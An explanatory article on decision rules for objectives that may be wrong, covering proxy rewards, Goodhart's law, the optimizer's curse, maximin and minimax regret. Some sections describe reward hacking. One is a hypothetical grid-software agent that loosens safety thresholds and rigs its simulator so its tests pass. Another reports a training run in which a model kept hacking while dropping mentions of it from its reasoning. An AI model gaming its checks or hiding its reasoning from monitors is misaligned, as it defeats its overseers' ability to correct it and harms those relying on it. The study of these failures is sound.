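# Decision rules that trade expected value for robustness to a misspecified objective

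## What it means for an objective to be wrong

In decision theory, the standard rule for an agent that is unsure what its choice will lead to is to maximize expected value. The agent assigns a number to how good each possible outcome would be, weights each number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. An agent following this rule takes the numbers as given. If they leave out something that matters, the option with the highest total may be a bad one, and searching more thoroughly for high totals tends to make the mistake worse.

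Economists, statisticians and engineers have long used rules that give up some expected value for protection against error, and AI researchers have added several since the mid-2010s. The older rules mostly guard against wrong probabilities or parameters and take the utility function as known. When an AI system has a badly written objective, the utility function itself is wrong, and it is far from obvious how much protection the older rules still give.

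### Expected utility and its three inputs

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes. Acts are what the agent can do, states are facts outside its control that bear on the result, and outcomes are what somebody ultimately cares about. A probability function P gives the likelihood of each state, a function f gives the outcome f(A, s) of doing act A in state s, and a utility function U gives each outcome a number. In the version that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, the expected utility of act A is

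EU(A) = Σₛ P(s) · U(f(A, s)),

where the sum runs over all states s.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 in any weather, getting wet is worth 0, and a dry walk without the umbrella is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

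Any of the three functions can be wrong, and an error in any of them can flip the advice. The probabilities are wrong if the real chance of rain is 0.4, which makes leaving the umbrella worth 6. The model of consequences is wrong if the umbrella leaks, because taking it in the rain then also ends in a soaking, and taking it is worth only 0.4 × 5 = 2. A utility function can rank every outcome correctly and still give bad advice if it has the sizes of the differences wrong. The encyclopedia entry gives a second set of utilities, with 4 for the walk with the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for the dry walk without it. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it only 4.

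The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), explains that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy a short list of axioms, such as transitivity, then some utility function reproduces those preferences through its expected values. That function is unique except for its scale and zero point, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit, so comparing the numbers of two different utility functions takes a further assumption. Some philosophers hold that preferences simply define utility, which leaves a person little room to be mistaken about her own utilities. There is more room for error when one party chooses on behalf of another, as AI systems nearly always do.

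### The true objective and the proxy

The true objective is the utility or reward function that the designers want the agent to serve, and the agent cannot observe it directly. What the agent has is a proxy objective: a utility or reward function that somebody wrote for it or that it learned from data, and which may differ from the true one. ("Reward" is the usual word in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from scores for what it does.)

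Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, build a formal model on this pair. A designer has a true reward r\* over outcomes and sends an agent a message about it, such as code or a data set of human choices. The agent builds a proxy r̂ from the message, learns how its environment works, and adopts the policy (a complete plan of behavior) with the highest expected r̂. If the message is k bits long, the proxy can hold at most k bits of information about r\*, no matter how much the agent later learns about the world.

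*Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that come up under some base policy. This seems to capture why designers pick the proxies they do, since the measure tracked what they cared about in the behavior they had seen. The correlation can then fail once an agent optimizes the proxy and leaves familiar behavior behind. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) applies a stricter test that makes no reference to familiar behavior. It calls a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there is any pair of policies where the proxy scores one higher and the true reward scores the other higher. Very few imperfect proxies could pass this test, and the paper concludes that a proxy must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimize.

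### A hospital booking system

In an invented example, an AI system books appointments for a hospital and can follow one of four plans: aggressive (A), moderate (B), current practice (C), or doing nothing (N). The designers gave it the objective U1, which counts patients seen. But they may really care about U2, which also counts rebookings, or U3, which counts missed urgent cases as well.

| Plan | U1 (proxy): patients seen | U2: also rebookings | U3: also missed urgent cases |
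|---|---|---|---|
| A, aggressive | 100 | 40 | −200 |
| B, moderate | 70 | 60 | 20 |
| C, current practice | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| N, do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entries in the table are already averages over who turns up and how long each visit takes. The probabilities and the model of consequences are therefore treated as settled, and only the utility function is in doubt. One point is also assumed to be worth the same in every column.

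By the harsher test, U1 and U3 are a hackable pair, since U1 ranks A above C and U3 ranks C above A. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts wrong proxies into three types. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. An ontological error uses different considerations to capture the same concept, and an error of scope measures the right thing over too narrow a domain. U1 is perhaps best seen as an extreme misweighting, because it gives no weight to rebookings or missed urgent cases. If the designers meant "patients seen" to stand for "care given", it looks more like an ontological error. A count that covered only daytime clinics would be an error of scope. These labels help a designer look for faults, but the system can't use them to tell which fault its objective has.

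A system that maximizes U1 picks plan A, which scores 100. A natural way to account for doubt about the objective is to average each plan's score over U1, U2 and U3. With prior weights of 0.90 on U1, 0.08 on U2 and 0.02 on U3, A scores 0.90 × 100 + 0.08 × 40 + 0.02 × (−200) = 89.2, against 68.2 for B and 49.9 for C, so the system still picks A. The possible disaster under U3 lowers A's score by only 4 points because its weight is 0.02. With equal weights of one third each, B scores highest at 50, followed by C at 48.3 and A at −20.

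### What new observations can and cannot correct

Once the booking system is running, its predictions can be checked against what happens. Data on how many patients fail to turn up correct its probabilities, and data on whether a tightly packed morning makes the afternoon clinic run late correct its model of consequences. The system may also come to predict missed urgent cases very accurately, but this doesn't affect its choices under U1, which assigns no value to them. Even a complete count of missed urgent cases would not contradict a utility function that leaves them out.

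Marklund and colleagues model this by assuming that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment. They illustrate the danger with an imagined coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its proxy is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code keeps passing. Better knowledge of the grid makes the agent more effective at this without changing its objective.

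The exception is an observation that is evidence about what the designers want. This requires the agent to have more than one candidate objective, and the observation to be more probable under some than under others. Suppose the designers of the booking system review plan A and reject it, which they would do with probability 0.05 if U1 were their true objective, 0.3 if U2 were, and 0.9 if U3 were. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the matching probability and rescales, which turns 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 into 0.517, 0.276 and 0.207. The averages become 21.4 for A, 56.9 for B and 49.0 for C, so the system switches to B after a single rejection. A system with U1 fixed as its only objective would treat the same rejection as a fact about which plans get through review.

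Marklund and colleagues list several sources of such evidence: feedback from a designer who watches the agent act, questions the agent asks the designer, and clues in the environment about what the designer wants. They leave open when such learning would be enough to avert catastrophe.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat the reward function it receives as evidence about the true objective, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's running example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target, but she doesn't consider lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into lava, because the reward wasn't designed to account for it. The robot can instead infer which true objectives could have led her to write this reward. The model assumes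 that a designer picks a proxy reward with probability proportional to exp(β × V), where V is the true value of the behavior that the proxy produces in the training environment and β measures how good she is at choosing proxies. Because there was no lava in training, an objective that penalizes lava and one that is indifferent to it explain her choice equally well. The robot stays uncertain between them and, if it also plans cautiously, avoids the lava.

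The same reasoning applies to the hospital if the designers tested the booking system only where C and N were available. All three functions score C above N, by 50, 50 and 45 points to 0. Either U1 or U3 would therefore have passed the test, so the designers' choice of U1 is not evidence for it over U3. This gives the agent good reason to distrust its proxy on plan A. But the agent has not learned what the designers think of plan A, and the method still depends on a given space of possible reward functions and a believable model of how designers make mistakes.

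### When the truth is not on the list

Being unsure which of three objective functions is right differs from being unsure whether any of them is. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti 2026) sets out terms from the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci. Risk is uncertainty about outcomes under a single probability model. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which model in a set is correct, assuming one of them is. Hansen and Marinacci reserve "misspecification" for the possibility that none of them is. AI research commonly uses the word more broadly, for any case in which the truth differs from the model or objective in use, whether or not another candidate is correct. The broad sense is more convenient for objectives, but it covers two situations that differ greatly in difficulty.

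Deep uncertainty is a related term for uncertainty in which no single probability distribution is known or agreed on. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the policy research organization RAND, applies the term more widely, to cases in which experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the model of the system, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. These are also the three inputs of expected utility. In public planning, values are often uncertain because stakeholders want different things, though each knows roughly what they want. The booking system is uncertain because its designers want something specific that it cannot access directly.

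Economists have a formal rule for the case in which every model on the list may be wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start from a set Q of models that the decision-maker finds well motivated and value an act f at

V(f) = min over all p of { Eₚ[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }.

Here p ranges over every probability distribution, including those outside Q, and c is a penalty that is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The decision-maker considers the worst case but gives less weight to models far from the list. If the penalty is infinite for everything outside Q, the rule reduces to the worst case within Q, which suits somebody who admits that the whole list may be wrong but isn't troubled by it. The utility function u never varies, so the rule protects only against wrong probabilities.

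Bayesian learning does not close the gap by itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses the usual assumption of realizability, that the true environment has nonzero probability in the agent's prior. Without this assumption, a Bayesian predictor that gives a hypothesis h the prior weight π(h) still never does worse than h by more than log(1/π(h)) on a logarithmic measure of predictive accuracy, whether or not h is true. But its beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and its conclusions about causes may be wrong. The problem looks worse for utility functions, because a poor model of the world at least produces surprises that somebody may notice. If the hospital also wants patients without a smartphone to get appointments, but none of U1, U2 and U3 includes this goal, shifting weight among the three columns cannot add it.

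A related objection to averaging over utility functions applies even when the list is complete. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, an essay by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a prior over utility functions moves the problem to specifying the prior and brings no new formal guarantee. In the appointment example, if U3 takes its extra weight from U1, plan A keeps its lead until the weight on U3 passes 0.104. The choice therefore depends on whether U3 deserves 0.02 or 0.11, and it is hard to see how anyone could defend one figure over the other. The essay proposes instead to assume an adversary with limited power to mislead the agent about its objective, and to look for rules that do well against every such adversary. One reader replied that describing the right class of adversaries may be no easier than describing the right class of utility functions.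 This is a reasonable objection, because a robust rule also needs inputs that can be wrong. Any advantage it has comes from using a rough bound on the error, which may be easier to defend than an exact probability.

### The price of robustness

If the proxy is right, a robust rule gives up value by not choosing the option the proxy ranks highest. The value given up is the difference between the two options' values under the proxy. The benefit of the rule is the loss it avoids if the proxy is wrong. For the booking system, the value given up and the loss avoided are always measured against plan A.

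| Choice instead of A | Pays if U1 is true | Buys if U2 is true | Buys if U3 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, moderate | 30 | 20 | 220 |
| C, current practice | 50 | 10 | 245 |
| N, do nothing | 100 | −40 | 200 |

Doing nothing is the worst of the three alternatives. It loses the most value, makes the outcome worse under U2, and gains less than B or C even under U3, so a hospital that books nobody is not being careful. The choice between B and C is closer. Moving from B to C loses a further 20 if U1 is true and 10 if U2 is, and gains 25 if U3 is.

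On the prior weights, B gives up 21.0 points of expected value and C gives up 39.3. Someone who trusts the weights, the list of candidates and the common scale has no reason to accept either loss, because the average already gives the disaster its proper weight. If U1 and U3 were the only candidates, B would beat A once the probability of U3 passed 30/250, or 12 percent, and C would beat A from about 17 percent. There is a case for a robust rule when nobody can say whether the probability is above or below those thresholds, or whether the right objective is among the candidates at all.

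## How optimization enlarges the error in an objective

If U3 is what the hospital's designers want, U1 overstates the value of plan A by 300 points, plan B by 50, plan C by 5 and doing nothing by 0. The error grows with the score, so a system that maximizes U1 chooses the plan that U1 overstates most. The numbers are invented, but this pattern can be expected more generally because an option can rank first either by being good or by having a large error in its favor, and searching harder for high scores tends to find more of both.

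### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when an analyst estimates the value of several options, the option with the highest estimate will, on average, turn out worse than its estimate. This happens even when each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors would average out to zero if the analyst could repeat the study many times.

Suppose two new booking plans are each worth 50, and a pilot study of either one is equally likely to give 40 or 60. If the studies are independent, at least one gives 60 three times out of four. A hospital that picks the plan with the better result therefore expects 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55 on average, but gets 50. If both studies always have the same error, the hospital expects 50 on average, which is correct. If their errors are always opposite, one plan always scores 60 and the overestimate grows from 5 to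 10.

The bias also grows with the number of options. For options of equal true value with independent normal errors, Smith and Winkler put the overestimate at 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one is then more likely to win on merit. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart it is 0.54, according to a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after finding a fault in their simulation. (The original paper had 0.22.)

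Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. The estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for j, and the true value of i is at most that of j, so i is overestimated by at least as much as j. Which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so the overestimate of j averages zero. The overestimate of i therefore averages zero or more.

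Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which pulls noisier estimates further toward the prior mean. Suppose plans of a certain kind are worth 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Plan X has an estimate of 70 with an error standard deviation of 20, and plan Y has an estimate of 65 with an error standard deviation of 5. With normal distributions, Bayes' rule keeps 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2 of X's lead over the prior mean and 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8 of Y's. The adjusted values are 54 for X and 62 for Y, so Y now ranks first. If both estimates were equally noisy, the adjustment would remove the disappointment without changing the choice. Ben-Haim objects that the decision-maker needs a source for these probability distributions.

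By "true value" Smith and Winkler mean roughly what the analyst would find with unlimited time and money, so a better study shrinks the error in their setting. A wrong objective such as U1 poses a further difficulty, because a larger pilot study would not shrink its error.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

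In regressional Goodhart, which is close to the optimizer's curse, selecting for a high measure also selects for the error in it. In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal at ordinary values but not at extreme ones. A clinic that sees 30 patients a day may well be better run than one that sees 20, but a clinic that sees 90 is probably not examining patients properly. In causal Goodhart, the measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Well-run clinics may have short waiting lists, but deleting names from a list doesn't improve a clinic. Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own aims, such as a department that is paid per visit and splits one visit into two.

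### Selection when the error is independent

The regressional variant is the easiest to treat mathematically. Write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the true value of an option and ξ is the error. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and normal, with mean zero and variances a and b. For normal variables, the average of G among options with a proxy score of m is m × Cov(G, M)/Var(M). Here Cov(G, M) = a and Var(M) = a + b, so

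E[G | M = m] = a/(a + b) × m.

The top fraction α by proxy has an average proxy score of √(a + b) × φ(z)/α, where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α and φ is the normal density. If a and b are both 1, the top tenth average 2.48 on the proxy and 1.24 in true value, while the top thousandth average 4.76 and 2.38. The overestimate and the true value both nearly double, so an agent in this position benefits from selecting more strictly.

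The proxy gets worse at telling the remaining options apart as selection becomes stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the correlation between the proxy M and the true value G within the selected group falls to zero, though extremely slowly, as the selected fraction α shrinks. They say selection becomes dangerous at roughly α = exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true value. If ε is 0.1, that means selecting about one option in 5 × 10²¹.

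A small model shows why errors with heavier tails behave very differently. Suppose half of all plans are good, with a true value of 1, and half are useless, with a true value of 0. A good plan scores above a threshold m if its error exceeds m − 1, and a useless plan does so if its error exceeds m. The share of good plans among those that pass depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of these two events. The table gives this share for a standard normal error, an exponential error with mean 0.5, and a power-law error that exceeds x with probability x^(−2.5) for any x above 1.

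| Threshold on the proxy | Good plans, normal error | Good plans, exponential error | Good plans, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 88% | 85% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 67% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 88% | 61% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 88% | 53% |

A normal error's tail falls off faster and faster, so one point of true value becomes a larger advantage as the threshold rises. Under the exponential error, a good plan is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to pass as a useless one at every threshold from 1 upward. Under the power law, the ratio is (m/(m − 1))^2.5, which approaches 1 as m grows. Any plan that scores 20 under the power law has a huge error, and a good plan is barely more likely to reach that score than a useless one. The best threshold in the power-law column is 2, which lets through 59 percent of all plans, and any higher threshold makes the selection worse.

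El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove corresponding results for a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential error, the average true value of the selected group levels off, which they call a weak Goodhart effect. With power-law error, they find a strong Goodhart effect, in which this average rises, then falls back toward the average of the whole population, and the correlation between M and G among the top options turns negative. If the true value also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is thicker. When the error has the thinner tail, the correlation among the top options approaches 1, and hard selection works very well.

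As a rough guide for the dangerous cases, they suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true value across all options. A correlation of 0.99 then allows selecting the top 14 percent, while selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. The guide can be far too strict. In one of their examples, where both parts follow power laws and ε is 1/256, the harm starts only when selecting around the top one in four million options.

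If the error is independent of the true value, too much selection can erase everything that moderate selection gained, but on average it can't do worse than picking at random. This is because a higher true value never lowers an option's chance of passing a threshold, so the options that pass are on average at least as good as the population they came from.

### When the error depends on the true value

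That limit no longer holds if bad options have larger errors than good ones. If the good plans in the small model have the normal error and the useless plans have the power-law error, good plans make up 47 percent of the plans above a threshold of 2 and 4 percent of those above 4.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two dependent cases. In the first, G and ξ are jointly normal with covariance c, and for high thresholds the average true value of the selected group is close to

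E[G | M > m] ≈ (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m.

Dependence between the true value and the error changes the slope. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, each extra point of proxy brings 0.8 points of true value if c is 0, about 0.71 if c is 0.25, and a full point if c is −0.25. Their result requires the true value to have a larger variance than the error, which guarantees that a + c is positive. Since a + c is the covariance of G with M, the slope can be negative only if the proxy and the true value move in opposite directions across the whole population. Under normal distributions, a proxy that is positively correlated with the true value overall therefore doesn't become harmful at the top. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the true value keeps rising even as the correlation within the selected group goes to zero.

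The paper's second case has an exponential true value with mean 1 and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the true value is small. The average true value of the selected group shrinks toward 0, the lowest possible value, like (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and b here sets how quickly the error's tail thins out. If the same error were independent of the true value, the average would return to 1. Oddly, a lighter tail makes the average fall faster. At m = 10η, the formula gives 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.0001 for b = 5. Tail weight alone is therefore a poor guide to the danger when error and true value are linked. The paper also uses "strong" only for cases like this one, where the true value approaches its minimum, so its label is stricter than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's.

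The loss can be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but a thicker tail at worse levels. As selection tightens, the average true value goes to minus infinity. With ε = 0.1, the overall correlation in this case is 0.995, so the problem couldn't be detected from the correlation or the size of a typical error.

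They also simulate a program that recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift toward whatever she has already seen. The proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with true value. The version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, has a true value of 986, while the highest true value of any version is 56,539. They don't present this toy model as strong evidence about real recommenders. But dependence of this kind seems likely wherever the most effective ways to raise a measure are themselves harmful, as when a hospital raises its patient count by cutting every appointment to five minutes.

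### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming any random error. In their model, true utility strictly increases in each of L attributes of the world, while the proxy strictly increases in some of them and omits the rest. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and all of them draw on shared resources, so at the limit of what is feasible, more of one means less of another. If an agent keeps raising the proxy until the attributes settle, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest level, because otherwise the agent could lower it further and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes.

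The harm from optimizing an incomplete proxy depends on the true utility. Suppose the hospital splits 100 staff hours between x hours of booked appointments and y hours held open for urgent cases, and its proxy counts only x. If the true utility is ln x + ln y, an even split is worth 7.8, a split of 99 to 1 is worth 4.6, and a split of 99.99 to 0.01 is worth about 0, with utility falling without limit as y approaches 0. If the true utility is √x + √y, it falls only from 14.1 at an even split to 10 when y is 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility arbitrarily low, as in the logarithmic case.

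The result holds only if the proxy omits something the designer values, the omitted thing trades off against what the proxy rewards, and the optimization runs for a long time. If holding hours open for urgent cases did not reduce booked appointments, the agent would have no reason to cut those hours. The paper finds that the designer can do better by revising the proxy as the optimization proceeds, or by using a proxy that refers to the full state of the world.

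### A penalty on shortcuts at Google

In a small training run at Google, a measure improved while the behavior behind it got worse. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways of getting a good score without properly doing the task, accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

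During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth, while the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled.

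In a comparable run without access to the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. This fits causal Goodhart well. The mentions had been a useful sign of hacking but didn't cause it, so penalizing them mostly removed the mentions rather than the hacking. Anyone who judged the run by reading the model's reasoning would have thought it was going well.

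### What a decision rule can do about it

A rule can limit selection pressure by accepting plans below the top of the ranking. In the power-law column above, an agent that picks at random from the plans scoring over 2 gets a good one 85 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent if it requires a score over 20. Random choice among good actions works on this principle. The best threshold is hard to choose because it depends on the tail of an error that nobody can observe directly.

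An agent can limit how large the error in its proxy objective gets. If the proxy is off by at most e points on every available option, the option it ranks first is at most 2e points worse than the truly best one, however hard the agent searches. Staying close to familiar behavior might secure such a bound, although penalties based on KL divergence can fail to do so when the error is heavy-tailed.

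Finally, a rule can use information about where the error is likely to be large. Smith and Winkler's adjustment does this by marking down the noisier estimate. Even crude information can be useful. The hospital has years of experience with plan C and none with plan A, so it has reason to trust U1's score for C more than its score for A, even if it doesn't know what U1 leaves out.

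## Maximin and minimax regret

Two rules from the mid-twentieth century require only a list of what could happen and a known utility function, so they can be used when the probabilities are unknown. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin, which selects the option whose worst possible result is best. Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret, which selects the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available choice.

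To apply them to the booking system, suppose the designers have settled on one utility function. The three columns of its table now stand for three seasons that may lie ahead: a quiet one, one with many rebookings, and one with a surge of urgent cases. (Rival utility functions, and the use of minimax regret in AI training, come later.)

### The two rules

Write u(a, s) for the value of plan a in season s. Maximin picks the plan with the highest value of

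min over s of u(a, s).

The regret of plan a in season s is its shortfall from the best plan for that season,

R(a, s) = max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s),

where b runs over all the available plans. Minimax regret picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The best available scores are 100 in a quiet season, 60 with many rebookings and 45 in a surge.

| Plan | Worst value | Regret, quiet | Regret, rebookings | Regret, surge | Greatest regret |
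|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, aggressive | −200 | 0 | 20 | 245 | 245 |
| B, moderate | 20 | 30 | 0 | 25 | 30 |
| C, current practice | 45 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| N, do nothing | 0 | 100 | 60 | 45 | 100 |

Maximin picks C and minimax regret picks B. B scores 25 points lower than C in a surge, but 20 higher in a quiet season and 10 higher in a season of rebookings. Maximin gives no weight to B's higher scores in those two seasons because both plans score lowest in a surge.

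The two rules agree whenever the best available score is the same in every state, since regret is then a constant minus the score. According to Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), Wald stated his rule in terms of negative income but regarded problems with this property as typical. Savage called regret "loss" because he found the word "regret" too emotionally charged.

Both men allowed the decision-maker to randomize. This doesn't help maximin here, since no plan scores more than 45 in a surge, but it helps minimax regret slightly. Choosing A with probability 0.02 and B otherwise lowers the maximum expected regret from 30 to 29.4, which is the expected regret in both a quiet season and a surge.

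*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) describes both rules as games against an imagined opponent, Nature, who picks a probability distribution over the states. If the game has an equilibrium, the rule's choice also maximizes expected utility under Nature's distribution, called the "least favorable prior". In the booking example, the prior for maximin makes the surge certain. The prior for minimax regret gives the quiet season 88 percent and the surge 12 percent, under which A and B both average 64.

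Both rules therefore still use probabilities implicitly, deriving them from the payoffs, with odd results. If A scored −500 in a surge instead of −200, the surge would have a probability of only 5.5 percent under the least favorable prior.

### How much one state can matter

Suppose the hospital adds a fourth state to its list, a strike, in which every plan scores −300. Maximin now rates all four plans as equal. If A lost one point less than the others in a strike, maximin would choose A, whatever happened in the other seasons. The tie violates Savage's sure-thing principle, by which a state where two options have the same outcome shouldn't affect the choice between them. Minimax regret still picks B when every plan scores −300 in a strike, because every plan then has zero regret in that state.

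Puppe and Schlag (2006) offer maximin's defenders a reply. John Milnor derived the rule from a set of axioms in 1954, and Puppe and Schlag show that these axioms still single out maximin if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. If the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, the axioms allow a decision-maker to ignore those states, so a hospital could leave the strike out.

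Minimax regret can also give an unlikely state too much weight. In the 1950s, Savage imagined a bet at even odds that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1 and refusing is worth 0, so betting and refusing both have a greatest regret of 1. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them lowers the greatest expected regret to one half. The rule therefore selects the coin toss however unlikely obsolescence is, although most people would gladly have bet against it.

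A statistical example in Savage's book shows that minimizing the worst-case error can bring a small gain there and much larger losses elsewhere. The task is to estimate an unknown proportion from 100,000 observations with a small squared error. The usual estimate is the observed share, which the minimax estimate shifts slightly toward one half. This shift lowers the expected error by about 0.6 percent if the true proportion is exactly 0.5, but raises it by 3.5 percent at 0.6 and by 55 percent at 0.8.

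Savage concluded that minimax regret is at best a rule of thumb. He thought it acceptable when the greatest regret it allows is small compared with what other serious options could lose. Someone using the rule can then respond to a confident tip by pointing to the most they could lose. Plan B fits this description fairly well, since its greatest regret is 30, compared with 245 for Plan A.

### A set of priors

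A decision-maker may have a set of plausible probability distributions rather than a single one or none at all. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) described situations in which many reasonable people make deliberate, orderly choices that don't fit any probabilities. One situation involves two urns, each with 100 balls that are red or black. The first urn has 50 of each color, and the mix in the second is unknown. A person who correctly guesses the color of a ball drawn from an urn wins $100.

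People commonly don't mind which color they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. If they assigned probabilities to the colors in the second urn, preferring the first urn for a bet on black would imply that the probability of black in the second is below one half, and preferring it for a bet on red would imply the same for red. The two probabilities would then add up to less than 1.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which appeared as a journal article in 1989, explain this pattern with a set C of priors. They value an act f at

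V(f) = min over p in C of Eₚ[u(f)].

If the probability of drawing black from the second urn could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on either color from that urn has a worst-case chance of winning of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the first urn.

Their rule weakens the independence axiom of expected utility. Independence requires that if f is better than g, a lottery between f and some third act h is better than the same lottery between g and h. It also makes a coin toss between two equally good acts as good as either act. But tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black in the second urn wins with probability one half, whatever the urn contains. People who dislike unknown odds therefore have good reason to prefer the toss as a hedge.

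Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when h is constant, that is, when it gives the same result in every state. They call this certainty-independence. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, by which a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. Preferences satisfy these two axioms and the usual ones of ordering, continuity and monotonicity exactly when the formula above represents the preferences for some utility function and some set of priors. The formula reduces to expected utility when the set contains one prior, and to Wald's maximin when it contains every possible prior.

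Suppose the hospital's probability of a season of rebookings is fixed at 0.08, and its probability of a surge ranges from 0.02 up to some limit. Every plan does worst at the limit. The rule picks A if the limit is below about 0.10, B if it is between 0.10 and 0.43, and C if it is above 0.43. A hospital that is unsure whether the probability of a surge is 0.15 or 0.35 can therefore choose B without deciding between them. It still has to justify the limit, and the theorem provides no basis for doing so. The theorem also yields a single utility function, so it represents doubt only about the state.

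### Evidence that makes no difference

Savage objected to maximin mainly because it can make evidence worthless. In his example, a man suspects that his ladder is defective. Buying a new one scores −1. Using the old one scores −10 if it is defective, because he is injured, and +1 if it is sound. Under maximin, he buys a new ladder, for a guaranteed score of −1.

Testing the old ladder doesn't change the choice under maximin. If the ladder is defective, no policy can score above −1, and trusting the test scores lower on average if defective ladders sometimes pass. He should therefore throw the ladder away no matter how many tests it passes. Under minimax regret, buying a new ladder has a regret of 2 if the old one is sound, and using the old one has a regret of 9 if it is defective. If the test errs one time in ten, following it has a maximum expected regret of 0.9, which is lower than either,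 so he should follow it.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a general result of this kind. In their setting, a policy maker uses normally distributed estimates to decide what share of a population will get a new policy, and even unlimited data might not reveal the better choice. In their main example, she has trial results from other countries and assumes a limit on how much the policy's effect differs between similar countries.

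Keeping the status quo and ignoring all the data is optimal under maximin if the status quo can do as badly in states where it is the better choice as it can in any state. No rule can beat the status quo in the states that favor it, so no rule's worst case can be better than the status quo's worst case in those states. By assumption, the status quo never does worse than that. The condition holds automatically if the decision maker knows exactly what the status quo is worth. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that if both options could be arbitrarily bad, typically every rule is optimal under maximin, which gives her no guidance.

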